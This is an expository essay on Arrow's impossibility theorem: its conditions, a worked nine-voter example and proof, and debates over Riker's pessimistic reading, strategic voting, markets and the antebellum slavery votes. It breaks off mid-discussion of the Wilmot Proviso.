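# Arrow's impossibility theorem: a verdict against democratic aggregation or a guide to designing it

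## What Arrow proved and the two ways of reading it

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. It concerns rules that take each person's ranking of some options (candidates, policies, distributions of income) and return a single ranking for the group. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no such rule can meet all of a short list of conditions that each look modest on their own. He found the proof as a graduate student in 1948, published it in 1950 and expanded it into a book the following year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) credits the result with setting the agenda for the modern field, and Arrow received the Nobel Prize in economics in 1972.

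*An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow* (Kelly, 1987) records how the problem arose. Arrow was spending a summer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, where mathematicians were applying game theory to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Olaf Helmer, a philosopher there, was uneasy because game theory attributes preferences to individuals, and a country is not an individual. Arrow replied that economists had already dealt with this, and Helmer suggested that he write up how. Arrow tried majority voting, which he knew would lead to trouble, and then a series of other rules. Within a few weeks he had proved that the search could not succeed.

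### Profiles, rules and a nine-voter election

Arrow's framework has a set of options X and a finite number of people, numbered 1 to n. Each person i has a ranking Rᵢ, which may include ties. "x Rᵢ y" means that i ranks x at least as high as y, and "x Pᵢ y" means that i ranks x strictly higher. A profile (R₁, …, Rₙ) lists one ranking for each person. A social welfare function f is a rule that turns each profile into one social ranking R, with P for strict social preference. "Social preference" is a technical term here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* points out that using it does not commit anyone to the view that groups have minds.

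Take nine voters and three options:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

The natural way to get a social ranking from this profile is to compare the options two at a time by majority vote. The group of four and the group of two rank A above B, so A beats B by 6 votes to 3. The four and the three rank B above C, so B beats C by 7 to 2. Although A beats B and B beats C, C beats A by 5 to 4, because the three and the two rank C above A. The margins, meaning the winner's votes minus the loser's, are 3, 5 and 1.

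This is a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each of the nine voters has a consistent ranking, but whichever option wins, there is another option that most voters prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet described the pattern in 1785, and Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) opens with a three-voter version of it.

The cycle also lets whoever sets the order of voting pick the result. Arrow noted that legislatures usually work through a range of proposals by successive votes on pairs. Suppose the nine voters do the same, with the winner of the first vote facing the remaining option. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C meets A first, C wins and then loses to B. Changing the result by changing the order is one kind of agenda manipulation, which also includes adding or removing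 options.

### The conditions other than independence

Arrow called his conditions value judgments and said they were open to question. The versions below are the ones later writers have settled on, and they differ slightly from his 1950 versions.

Unrestricted domain requires the rule to return a social ranking f(R₁, …, Rₙ) for every possible profile, meaning every list of n rankings of X. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so nine voters can produce 13⁹ profiles, about 10.6 billion. Arrow's reason for the condition was that someone who chooses a rule before learning what people want needs one that works whatever they turn out to want. He did not think the condition was always appropriate. If it is known beforehand that people care only about their own consumption, he wrote, the rule need cover only the rankings that such people could have.

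Arrow put the next requirement into the definition of a social welfare function. The social ranking must be complete (for all x and y, x R y or y R x) and transitive (if x R y and y R z, then x R z). Majority voting violates transitivity in the nine-voter election. Arrow first argued that a social ranking ought to reflect rational choice, as an individual's does. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that there is no reason to expect a collective to share this property of persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow gave another reason in the second edition of his book, in 1963, which was that with a transitive ranking, the final choice does not depend on the path taken to it. The three voting orders above show the path dependence he wanted to avoid. This second argument is better because it does not rely on an analogy between a society and a person.

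Weak Pareto is the unanimity condition that if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y. Arrow thought it "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". In 1950 he derived it from three other conditions. The first was that an option that rises in individuals' rankings must never lose a social preference it already had. The second was that the rule must not settle any comparison regardless of what people prefer. The third was independence of irrelevant alternatives, which limits the information a rule may use when it compares two options.

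Last, there must be no dictator, meaning no person d such that x P_d y implies x P y for every pair of options and every profile. Arrow wanted collective methods of choice, and he observed that dictatorship achieves consistency easily because only one will is involved. The definition concerns agreement between one person's ranking and society's, not power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a committee of three that votes by majority and has one member who always adopts the opinions of whoever sits nearest. That member is never on the losing side and so counts as a dictator, despite being a follower. This oddity mostly disappears when the domain is unrestricted, because a dictator must then prevail even in profiles where everybody else disagrees.

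### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The remaining condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), has caused most of the argument. It requires the social ranking of x and y to depend only on how individuals rank x against y. Formally, for any two profiles (R₁, …, Rₙ) and (R′₁, …, R′ₙ), if every Rᵢ orders x and y the same way as R′ᵢ, then the social rankings R and R′ must also order x and y the same way.

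Majority voting on pairs satisfies IIA, since a count of A against B uses only voters' opinions about A and B. Plurality voting, which ranks options by their number of first places, violates it. In the nine-voter election, plurality gives A four, B three and C two, so A ranks above C. If the three voters with the ranking B, C, A swap B and C, C has five first places and moves above A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and C. The winner also changes if B drops out, because the three voters who liked B best then vote for C, and C beats A by 5 to 4. This makes B a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes which of the others wins.

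Arrow motivated the condition with a case of this second sort, in which a candidate dies after voters have filed complete lists of preferences. He argued that the officials should strike out the dead candidate's name and apply the rule to what is left. Otherwise, the result would depend on whether the candidate happened to die before or after polling day. In his numerical example, three voters rank four candidates, who get four points for each first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a fourth. Two voters submit x, y, z, w and the third submits z, w, x, y, so x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y is removed, x and z tie, even though all three voters rank y below x.

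According to Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation*, Arrow's main argument for IIA was that it prevents agenda manipulation. Arrow's 1950 paper discusses accidental changes to the list of candidates rather than deliberate ones, but the argument extends easily to both. If a candidate's death can change the outcome by shortening the list, a party can also change it by persuading someone to stand or withdraw.

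The argument has a gap, however, which the philosopher Bengt Hansson pointed out in 1973. When a candidate dies, the set of options shrinks but voters' opinions stay the same, whereas IIA concerns changes in opinion over a fixed set of options. Connecting the two cases takes an extra assumption, that after any withdrawal the officials look only at rankings of the surviving options. Suppose also that a withdrawal must never alter the social order of the survivors. If options withdraw until only x and y remain, the officials order x and y using only individual opinions about those two, and the result must match their order in the full ranking. The full ranking therefore satisfies IIA. So the protection against manipulation requires IIA only if the officials discard what voters said about the withdrawn options.

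Other objections concern whether the condition is reasonable. Ian Little wrote in 1952 that if tastes change, we should expect a new social order, which need not resemble the old one in any particular way. Gerry Mackie (2003) found an equivocation in the word "irrelevant". In the American presidential election of 2000, it seems right that the social ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But IIA also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Arrow's second defence, in 1963, was that preferences among unavailable options cannot be observed. That does not justify excluding preferences about Nader, which were as observable as any others. Iain McLean has also defended IIA on the ground that rules without it give voters an incentive to misreport their rankings. That may be a good reason to want IIA, but it was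 not Arrow's, since he told Kelly that he had deliberately left strategic voting out of his thesis.

Arrow acknowledged how much the condition rests on a moral opinion. In 1950 he described a society that divides bread and wine in a way everyone finds fair, with more wine and less bread for those who love wine. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration", and he added that this was a valid judgment "to me at least".

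### Why the framework has no utilities in it

Arrow's rules use only rankings. In the nine-voter election, they take into account that five people put C above A and four put A above C, but not whether the four would be desperate under C while the five only slightly prefer it. Arrow chose this restriction. He had learned economics from Harold Hotelling, who insisted that the theory of demand needs only the order of a consumer's preferences, not their strength, and Arrow told Kelly that whenever he met a utility function he translated it into an ordering. In his 1951 book he went further and wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Even if we could measure how strongly each person feels, we would have no common unit for deciding how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference.

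IIA also prevents a rule from inferring the strength of voters' preferences from their rankings. A voter who ranks B between A and C perhaps prefers A to C more strongly than a voter who ranks A directly above C. But a rule that gave weight to this difference would be using opinions about B to decide between A and C. Arrow wrote that the domain condition and IIA together exclude comparisons of utility between people, whether by direct measurement or by way of other options. He then restated his theorem with this exclusion as its premise.

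Arrow's doubt about adding up utilities was more about measurement than morals. In 1986 he described himself to Kelly as a "utilitarian manqué" who didn't object to adding utilities if there was something there to add. Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* reports that he later accepted that the theorem doesn't cover voting systems based on ratings.

### The proof

The proof assumes that f satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and IIA, and that it always returns a complete and transitive ranking. It shows that f must then have a dictator by examining which groups can determine society's ranking. A group G is decisive for x over y if society ranks x strictly above y whenever every member of G does, whatever everyone else prefers. G is nearly decisive for x over y if this holds at least when everyone outside G strictly prefers y to x.

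**Step 1: a group that is nearly decisive for one pair is decisive for all pairs.** Let G be nearly decisive for x over y, and let z be any third option. Suppose the members of G rank x first, then y, then z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z and may order x and z in any way. Unrestricted domain guarantees that f is defined for every such profile.

- Society ranks x above y, because G is nearly decisive for that pair.
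- Society ranks y above z, by weak Pareto, because everybody does.
- Society therefore ranks x above z, by transitivity.
- By IIA, the social order of x and z depends only on individual opinions about x and z. The members of G had x above z and the others had any opinion they liked. So G is decisive for x over z.

A mirror-image argument replaces the first option in the pair. Let the members of G rank z, then x, then y, and let everyone else rank x below both y and z. Society ranks z above x by weak Pareto and x above y by near decisiveness, so it ranks z above y, and IIA makes G decisive for z over y. Repeating the two replacements extends G's decisiveness from the original pair to any other. For example, x over y leads to x over z, then y over z, then y over x.

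This step surprised Arrow. His first version of the theorem had assumed that nobody may dictate the ranking of even a single pair. He told Kelly that he tried to construct a rule with different dictators for different pairs, to show that this strong assumption was necessary, but could not. He found that, given transitivity, dictatorship over one pair "sort of propagates itself".

**Step 2: any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.** The nine-voter election provides the profile we need. Suppose the seven voters in the first two rows of the table are decisive. All seven rank B above C, so society does too. Because the social ranking is complete, there are two possibilities for how society ranks A and C.

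- Society ranks A strictly above C. Only the group of four wanted that, and the other five wanted the opposite. By IIA the same thing happens in every profile where A and C divide the voters in this way, so the four are nearly decisive for A over C. By Step 1 they are decisive for everything.
- Society ranks C at least as high as A. Since B is above C, transitivity puts B above A. Only the group of three wanted that, against the other six. By IIA and Step 1, the three are decisive for everything.

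The same argument works for numbers other than four, three and two. We can split any decisive group into two parts and give one part the ranking A, B, C, the other B, C, A, and everyone outside the group C, A, B. Unrestricted domain again guarantees that f produces a result, and one of the two parts must be decisive.

**Step 3: the group shrinks to one person.** Weak Pareto makes the set of all voters decisive. We can apply Step 2 to this set, then to the smaller group that results, and so on until only one decisive voter remains. With nine voters, this takes at most eight rounds. The remaining voter is a dictator, so no rule satisfies all the conditions.

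Under majority voting, any five of the nine voters are decisive, so the seven are too, but neither the four nor the three can impose anything. Majority voting avoids having a dictator only because its output in this profile is a cycle, which lacks the transitivity used in Step 2. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved that any rule that keeps all the other conditions produces a cycle in some profile, and that in some profile the cycle includes every option.

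Step 3 also needs the number of people to be finite. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, gave a different proof for rankings without ties. He showed that, under IIA, any profile in which nobody has dictatorial power can be turned into one in which the social ranking contradicts a preference everyone shares. His proof also needs a finite population, but only for its last stage, which shows that the same person holds dictatorial power at every profile. In 1950 Arrow wrote out the proof of the general theorem only for two people. Some years later Julian Blau found a mistake in the version in Arrow's book, and Arrow fixed it by strengthening the domain condition.

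A designer who wants to avoid the conclusion has to block one of these steps, and some ways of doing so are more promising than others. Restricting the domain can remove the profile on which Step 2 depends, but the restriction has to be substantial, because the proof still works if even three of the options can appear in every possible order. Relaxing transitivity slightly helps only a little. If strict social preference has to be transitive but ties need not be, non-dictatorial rules exist, but Allan Gibbard showed that they are all oligarchies, in which a fixed group imposes whatever its members unanimously want and each member can veto any strict social preference. Giving up weak Pareto while keeping IIA is even worse. According to a theorem of Robert Wilson's that Vannucci cites, if the rule fixes no strict preference in advance, the only remaining rules are dictatorship, the systematic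 reversal of one person's ranking, and a permanent tie among all options.

IIA plays a different role from the other conditions. Steps 1 and 2 use it to extend the result from one carefully built profile to every profile in which each voter ranks a particular pair the same way as in the original. Without IIA, the victory of the four over the five would have no consequences for any other election.

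### What Arrow made of his theorem

Arrow first called the result an impossibility theorem. Tjalling Koopmans, his superior at the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute in Chicago, thought the name too pessimistic. Arrow told Kelly that he changed it to "general possibility theorem" to please Koopmans.

In 1950 Arrow was fairly gloomy about procedures, but he saw a way out. He concluded that if people's values can vary widely, the sovereignty of voters is incompatible with collective rationality. He wanted to keep IIA and the ban on comparing utilities, and he thought giving up rationality would have such radical consequences that it was worth seeing what followed from keeping it. The remaining option was to relax the domain condition. Social choice would be possible where people already shared enough of their ethical norms, but a voting rule could not create that agreement.

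By 1986 Arrow had shifted his attention to a different condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). He said of his original decision to consider only opinions about the pair in question that "if I had realized how crucial it was, I might have been more disturbed". Asked which open problem he would most like to see solved, he chose how to weaken IIA without dropping it. He pointed out that sensible arguments about social choice often use a third option to compare two others, and he did not want to rule them out. When Kelly asked whether he expected this to produce a good procedure or a deeper impossibility, Arrow began to say that he was expecting a possibility result, then corrected himself and said he was hoping for one. Wikipedia also attributes to him the summary "All I proved is that all can work badly at times", which is milder than most summaries of the theorem.

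### The pessimistic and the constructive reading

That remark is close to the weak form of the pessimistic reading, on which no rule is entirely free of arbitrariness. Any method of ranking three or more options will, for some profiles, either let the outcome depend on something that seems like it shouldn't matter, such as the list of candidates or the order of the votes, or return no ranking. Anyone who regards each of Arrow's conditions as desirable has to accept this much, because it follows from the proof.

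The strong form is that no democratic rule is acceptable, so talk of a collective will is empty. Its best-known advocate is the political scientist William Riker. Vannucci, who calls this the "dark" view of the theorem, sets out the reasoning behind it. Dictatorship is unacceptable, and a rule without a dictator must satisfy IIA to resist agenda manipulation, in which case it will sometimes override a unanimous public. If the rule does not resist manipulation, its results may reflect only successful manoeuvring. Either way, nobody can trust the ranking as a statement of the general interest. The argument depends on a premise that is not part of the theorem, that IIA is the only defence against manipulation and a rule without it is worthless.

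On the constructive reading, which Vannucci calls the "bright side", the theorem is a guide to design. The weak form of this reading is that at least one condition can be relaxed with an acceptable loss. It leaves open which condition that is and whether the answer is the same for a parliament as for a tax policy. The strong form is that one relaxation is clearly right. Pearce (2021), for example, argues in *Individual and Social Welfare* that IIA is an unfortunate idea Arrow took over from the logical positivism of his day, and that the usual view of the theorem as a disturbing paradox is unnecessary and unnatural. This form, too, needs an additional premise, that what IIA was supposed to protect is either not valuable or available by other means.

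The two weak forms are compatible, and Arrow seems to have held both. The strong forms contradict each other, and the dispute between them is about how often a given rule goes wrong, how badly, and who can benefit. In the nine-voter election, for example, electing A overrules the five voters who prefer C to A, electing B overrules the six who prefer A to B, and electing C overrules the seven who prefer B to C.

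## Riker's argument that elections cannot reveal a popular will

William Riker based a theory of democracy on the strong pessimistic reading in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He taught at the University of Rochester, where he founded a school that applied game theory and social choice theory to politics. Riker had once held the populist view that the book attacks. Pierre Lemieux, reviewing the book for the Cato Institute, quotes him as saying that he gave up the view only after some twenty years of thinking about the work of Arrow and the economist Duncan Black.

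### The argument in steps

Riker used "populism" to mean two propositions, not hostility to elites or a style of campaigning. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, takes them from the end of Riker's book: what the people want, as a corporate entity, ought to be social policy, and "the people are free when their wishes are law". Riker's "liberalism" is the equally narrow view that "the function of voting is to control officials, and no more", a line quoted by Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014) in *Empirical social choice*. Both words therefore name ways of interpreting elections, and a populist and a liberal can disagree about what the same ballots mean.

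The argument against populism runs as follows.

1. Populism tells governments to carry out the will of the people, so it needs a popular will that voting can discover.
2. Reasonable voting rules can choose different winners from the same rankings, and every rule violates some reasonable standard of fairness or consistency.
3. Results therefore depend on the rule as well as on what voters think, and nothing in the voters' opinions marks out one rule as the correct one.
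4. Under any rule a society might adopt, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings, and whoever controls the agenda can sometimes steer the result.
5. Observers cannot reliably tell a steered result from a sincere one.
6. So no election result reveals a popular will, and populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty".

Steps 2 and 3 are an argument from rival rules, and steps 4 and 5 are an argument from manipulation. Both concern preferences. Riker began from Rousseau, for whom the general will is the objectively correct common interest and citizens vote on what it is. But the political scientist Keith Dowding observes in *Can Populism Be Defended?* (2006) that Riker soon moved from this idea to elections in which people vote for what they prefer, and never really attacked the original idea. His arguments are therefore weaker against the view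 that voting is a way to find the right answer to a factual question.

### One electorate, several winners

The nine-voter election illustrates step 2. Four voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A, and two rank C, A, B.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Most first places (plurality) | A 4, B 3, C 2 | A |
| Fewest last places | B 2, A 3, C 4 | B |
| Majority votes, A against B and then the winner against C | A beats B 6–3, C beats A 5–4 | C |

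Riker remarked that even Zeus, knowing every voter's true tastes, could not predict the social choice without also knowing the voting method. He called such results "arbitrary". Dowding explains that this means no one can claim the result is the true reading of the voters' rankings. It does not mean the result is random, since anyone who knows the method and the rankings can work out the winner.

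This electorate has a majority cycle, which makes disagreement among voting rules easy to produce, but rules can also disagree without one. Dowding adapts an example from the political theorist Gerry Mackie, one of Riker's main critics, in which nine guests at a reception will all get the same drink. Five come from the Business School and rank the drinks beer, coffee, water, tea, milk, pop. Four come from the Theology School, where everyone is teetotal, and rank them coffee, water, tea, milk, pop, beer. Beer beats each of the other drinks by 5 votes to 4. The Borda count, which gives a drink one point for every drink ranked below it on each ballot, gives coffee 40 points and beer only 25, because the four Theology guests rank beer last. Riker's own cases included a group of scientists choosing spacecraft trajectories, whose rankings produced three different winners under five methods.

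If every vote were between only two options, the rules would produce the same winner. Riker knew that majority rule is the only method for two options that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. But somebody must first reduce the field to two, and according to Lemieux's Cato Institute review, Riker objected that using a primary to do this no longer treats the options alike.

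Arrow's theorem supports step 3 because a method that satisfied all his conditions would have a special claim to be correct, and the theorem shows that no such method exists. Different rules can still pick the same winner. If seven of the nine voters put A first, A wins under plurality, under the Borda count and under every order of majority votes. Riker himself said that the social choice is sometimes as much a product of the method as of what people want, and that we usually never know when. Yet if the ballots contain full rankings, anyone can apply several rules to them and see whether the winner changes. The claim that we cannot know depends on doubting that the ballots are sincere, so the argument from rival rules needs the argument from manipulation.

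A second reason is that a populist might concede that no rule is uniquely correct, pick a good one, and agree in advance to treat its winner as the popular will. Dowding calls this the weak form of populism, and steps 2 and 3 do not refute it.

### Strategic voting and control of the agenda

Riker's answer relied on a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite published independently in 1975. Patty and Penn (2015), in *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, stress two differences from Arrow's theorem. The voting rule has to produce only a winner, not a whole ranking, and it has to work with the preferences voters report, which may not be their true ones.

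Let F be a rule that takes a ranking without ties from each voter and returns one winner. Let p be the profile of true rankings, in which voter i has the ranking ≻ᵢ. Write (≻ᵢ′, p₋ᵢ) for the profile in which i submits a false ranking ≻ᵢ′ and everyone else tells the truth. F is strategy-proof if no voter can get a winner they prefer by lying: for every p, every i and every ≻ᵢ′, either the lie leaves the winner unchanged or F(p) ≻ᵢ F(≻ᵢ′, p₋ᵢ). F is dictatorial if there is one voter whose favorite among the options that can win always wins.

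The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any voting rule that selects a winner for every profile of voters' preferences and allows at least three options to win. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial.

One proof uses Arrow's theorem. Suppose the voting rule F is strategy-proof and x wins at some profile. If voters change their rankings one at a time, and no one moves an option from below x to above it, x must keep winning. Suppose instead that one voter's change made y win. That voter must have ranked x above y before the change, or they would have gained by lying. They still rank x above y afterwards, so a voter whose true ranking was the new one would gain by submitting the old one, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

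We can construct a social ranking from F by moving each pair x and y to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and ranking the winner higher. The fact just proved ensures that this ranking is transitive and satisfies weak Pareto and IIA. By Arrow's theorem, it has a dictator, and that person's favourite always wins under F.

The nine voters can also illustrate why manipulation is hard to detect. Suppose the chair of the meeting wants C and therefore schedules A against B first, which elects C if everyone votes sincerely. If two of the four voters who rank A, B, C vote for B in the first round, B beats A by 5 to 4 and then C by 7 to 2, and the two avoid C, their last choice. An observer who sees only the tallies could equally well conclude that these two voters sincerely rank B, A, C, in which case B would beat both rivals without any manipulation. This kind of situation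 underlies Riker's statement, quoted in Bet On It's *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*, that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones".

Whoever controls the agenda can also add options. In Dowding's continuation of the drinks story, the university has committed to the Borda count, and an organiser who wants alcohol adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business guests rank the new drinks just below beer, and the theologians rank them below everything else. Beer now beats coffee by 61 points to 56, although nobody has changed their mind about either. If the theologians see what is happening, they can falsely rank beer last, which cuts its score to 45 and lets coffee win again. Riker later called such manoeuvres "heresthetics". He also used the term for raising a new issue to split an existing majority, as he believed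 Lincoln had done with slavery.

The theorem is weaker than step 5 requires. It guarantees that under every non-dictatorial rule, some voter at some profile could gain by lying, but it doesn't establish how common such profiles are or whether voters in them know enough to take advantage. Riker thought manipulation was frequent, a historical claim that Mackie disputes case by case. Yet according to Lemieux, Riker also admitted that strategic voting is unlikely except in small groups. Dowding is less sure, since a voter who abandons a hopeless favourite for a candidate with a chance is already voting strategically.

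Even frequent manipulation would not make every result meaningless. A post on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, argues that Riker treats anything short of proof as no knowledge at all. We may be unable to rule out that manipulation explains why Social Security, the American pension programme, has survived, but the best guess is still that the programme is very popular. Dowding finds the same mistake in some of Riker's statements, and compares it to concluding from one misheard remark that he can never know what his wife has said. Surveys also provide evidence of what people want, and as Mackie notes, an agenda-setter can manipulate a vote only by knowing fairly well what the voters prefer. Steps 4 and 5 therefore support only the weaker claim that a vote count alone does not establish what voters wanted.

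Dowding nevertheless defends a version of Riker's conclusion. He argues that a vote never expresses anyone's ranking of all possible social states, because ballots offer only candidates who chose to stand and could find the money or a party. This is true, but it refutes only populists who claim that elections reveal such rankings. The missing candidates matter much less to the claim that elections show which of the available options people prefer.

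### Elections as a way to remove officials

Riker wanted governments to stop looking for a social ranking and to keep elections as a threat. Voters can disagree about what they want from an official as long as they can throw out one who performs badly. Officials' fear of being thrown out should discourage both oppression and inefficiency. Riker described the result, in a phrase Ingham quotes, as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

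Riker also favoured institutions that limit what a winning majority can do, including a legislature with two chambers, decentralised government and, with less emphasis, independent courts. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he judged that the main protection against populist excess was the constitutional limits inherited from the eighteenth-century Whigs. He opposed proposals to let citizens' juries instruct members of Congress or to let the public vote on laws at the push of a button.

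But removing an official is also a collective choice. Suppose A is the incumbent in the nine-voter election. A stays in office under plurality, but B takes over if the winner is the candidate with the fewest last places. The voters' opinions of A are the same in both cases, so whether A keeps the job depends on the rule. Challengers can also enter the race to divide the opposition, and voters can misreport their rankings, just as they can in a vote on policy.

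Dowding thinks the liberal view can accommodate this. Elections will sometimes remove a good official and keep a bad one, but officials have a reason to behave as long as bad ones are more likely to lose. The reply is sound but incomplete, because whether bad officials are more likely to lose depends partly on the voting rule. Suppose the two voters who rank C first turn against A and now rank the candidates C, B, A. Five of the nine voters now rank A, the incumbent, last, but A still wins under plurality with four votes. Anyone who wants elections to punish bad officials has to ask which rules do so reliably, and that question resembles the one Riker wanted to drop.

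Ingham challenges Riker's definition with two invented regimes. In the first, someone rolls a hundred dice after the votes are in, and the incumbent leaves only if a challenger has a majority and every die shows a six. Removal is possible, which is all that Riker's definition strictly requires, but even when a challenger has a majority the chance is 1 in 6¹⁰⁰, too small to worry any official. Ingham therefore revises the definition to require that any majority can ensure the incumbent's removal by acting together. Elections in the second regime meet this requirement, but only members of a privileged class stand for office, and they all favour the same policies, which everyone outside the class rejects. Voters can remove one of them only to get another. Explaining what is wrong with this regime requires saying that policy does not respond to what the citizens want.

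Ingham shows that any definition of responsiveness that also covers elections in which no option beats all the others has at least one of three defects. Under such a definition, a responsive government treats citizens unequally, sometimes picks y over x when everyone prefers x, or sometimes switches from x to y after a change of opinion that made x *more* popular relative to y. He concludes that, contrary to Riker, the argument threatens representative democracy more than direct democracy. Members of a popular assembly control the law directly because they vote on it, whether or not their collective preferences are consistent. Citizens who only elect others control the law, if at all, through representatives who respond to their wishes, and Riker says those wishes have no collective meaning.

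Ingham is right that the removal view needs some notion of what voters want, but a minimal one is enough. Any rule that satisfies weak Pareto will remove an incumbent whom everybody ranks below the same challenger, and in a two-candidate race, majority rule removes an incumbent whom most voters rank below the challenger. These judgments don't require a complete social ranking. But populists can use them too, which is a problem for Riker. A lopsided referendum can show that the public rejects a policy if a lopsided vote can show that it rejects an official.

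### Buchanan's objection to the question

James Buchanan had attacked the search for a social ranking almost thirty years before Riker, in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954). He saw no reason to expect a collective to have consistent preferences, as a person does. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, he and Gordon Tullock later wrote that the idea of a rational group is hard to understand unless one thinks of society as an organism. In their view, only individuals have goals, so only individuals can pursue them rationally or irrationally.

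Riker and Buchanan both deny that there is a popular will, but for different reasons. Riker thinks the populist's question of what the people want could have had an answer, but that the theorems show voting does not provide one. Buchanan thinks the question itself is a mistake, and would think so even if Arrow had found a perfect rule. The economist Donald Boudreaux, writing as DBx (2017) in *Quotation of the Day*, conflates the two arguments when he quotes Buchanan's 1954 article and adds that Arrow proved there is no will of the people. Arrow proved that certain conditions on an aggregation rule are inconsistent, and concluding from this that there is no popular will requires Riker's further premises.

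Riker took a cycle as a sign that the result has no meaning, but Buchanan thought a succession of temporary majorities was better than one permanent majority exploiting the same minority. If the nine voters can reopen their decision at any time, the cycle gives each group its favourite in turn, whereas four of them might never get theirs if the other five shared a single ranking.

This is a good reason not to treat every cycle as a failure, but it assumes decisions are reversible and votes are frequent. When a legislature votes once on whether to build a dam or go to war, the losers get no later chance to win. If there is a cycle, the person who sets the order of voting can choose the result, and the voters who lose have grounds for complaint even if society has no mind and so cannot be irrational.

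### Whether markets escape the theorem

Some economists infer from this that more decisions should be left to the market. In *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, Boettke and Leeson argue that voting cannot produce a coherent social choice. They apply this to market socialism, which they say depends on democratic decisions or a stable social welfare function to allocate resources. Lemieux argues more generally, in a Cato Institute review, that buyers choose for themselves, and that it would be silly to call the number of chocolate bars people buy inconsistent with the amount of beer they drink. In a market, he says, people get what they want within their budgets, whereas a vote imposes one outcome on everyone.

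Dowding replies that the comparison holds elections to a standard it does not apply to markets. If he buys a pint of beer instead of a bottle of champagne, this shows only that he prefers beer given what he can afford, not which distribution of income or which economy he would prefer. Market bargaining involves misreporting too. In his example, a seller who would take £280,000 for a house asks for £320,000, a buyer who would pay £300,000 offers £260,000, and they settle on £290,000. The price records only what they were prepared to agree to. One may answer that Arrow's theorem does not apply to markets because they are not meant to express a collective preference, but on Riker's liberal view elections are not meant to express one either.

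Arrow's book treated both voting and the market as methods of social choice. His theorem does not apply directly to the market as a description of how people trade, because a market does not rank all possible states of society and so is not a social welfare function. But anyone who says that the market's outcome is what society prefers must explain how millions of individual rankings of whole social states combine into that preference, and Arrow's conditions apply to that explanation as they would to a vote.

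The better argument for markets is that they reduce the number of matters on which people need a common decision. This works for chocolate and beer, but not for tax rates, pollution limits or the property law that markets rely on, because everyone has to live under the same rules and some procedure has to choose them.

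## The American slavery votes and the record of voting cycles

Riker drew much of his evidence that cycles and manipulation occur in real politics from the disputes over slavery before the American Civil War. In *Democracy Defended*, Gerry Mackie (2003) re-examined the records and concluded that almost every reported cycle was an error and that none was troubling. He explains his motive in the opening chapter, *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics*. Before graduate school he had led a forestry workers' cooperative and organised election campaigns, and the models of democratic chaos he encountered at university matched nothing he had seen.

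*Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Mackie's chapter on Lincoln's election, summarises Riker's account of American politics from 1820 to 1860. In that account, Democratic leaders kept slavery out of national politics with the Missouri Compromise of 1820. For a generation the parties competed over economics, with the Democrats representing farming interests and the Whigs commercial ones. The northern Whigs, who usually lost, looked for an issue that would divide the Democrats. According to Riker, they first tried to create a voting cycle with the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, and their last and most successful attempt was the election of Abraham Lincoln in 1860. A second issue can create a cycle because voters who weigh two issues may not line up on a single scale from one extreme to the other, and each option can then lose to another by majority vote.

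### The Wilmot Proviso

On 8 August 1846, during the war with Mexico, President James Polk asked Congress for $2,000,000 to negotiate a peace and, in effect, begin buying northern Mexico. According to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Wilmot Proviso*, a group of Democrats led by David Wilmot proposed an amendment that barred slavery from any land acquired. The House passed the amended bill almost entirely along sectional lines. The Senate took it up but never voted, and the issue returned in February 1847.

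Congress therefore had three options: the plain appropriation, the appropriation with the ban on slavery, and no appropriation at all. In *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, the chapter on the Proviso, Mackie (2003) attributes to Riker the claims that legislators' preferences among these options formed a cycle and that the least desired option, no appropriation, nevertheless prevailed at first. If "least desired" means that majorities preferred each of the other two, the two claims cannot both be true of the same rankings, because every option in a three-way cycle beats one of the others.

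A roll call records a yes or no on one question, so researchers have to infer a legislator's ranking of three options from several votes and from what he seems to have wanted. A southern Democrat who wanted the land and rejected the ban would rank the plain appropriation first, while a northern Democrat who agreed with Wilmot would rank the amended bill first. A northern Whig who opposed taking Mexican land, but wanted any such land to be free of slavery, is harder to place because he could sincerely vote for the amendment and then against the amended bill, or vote for the amended bill in the hope that the Senate would kill it.

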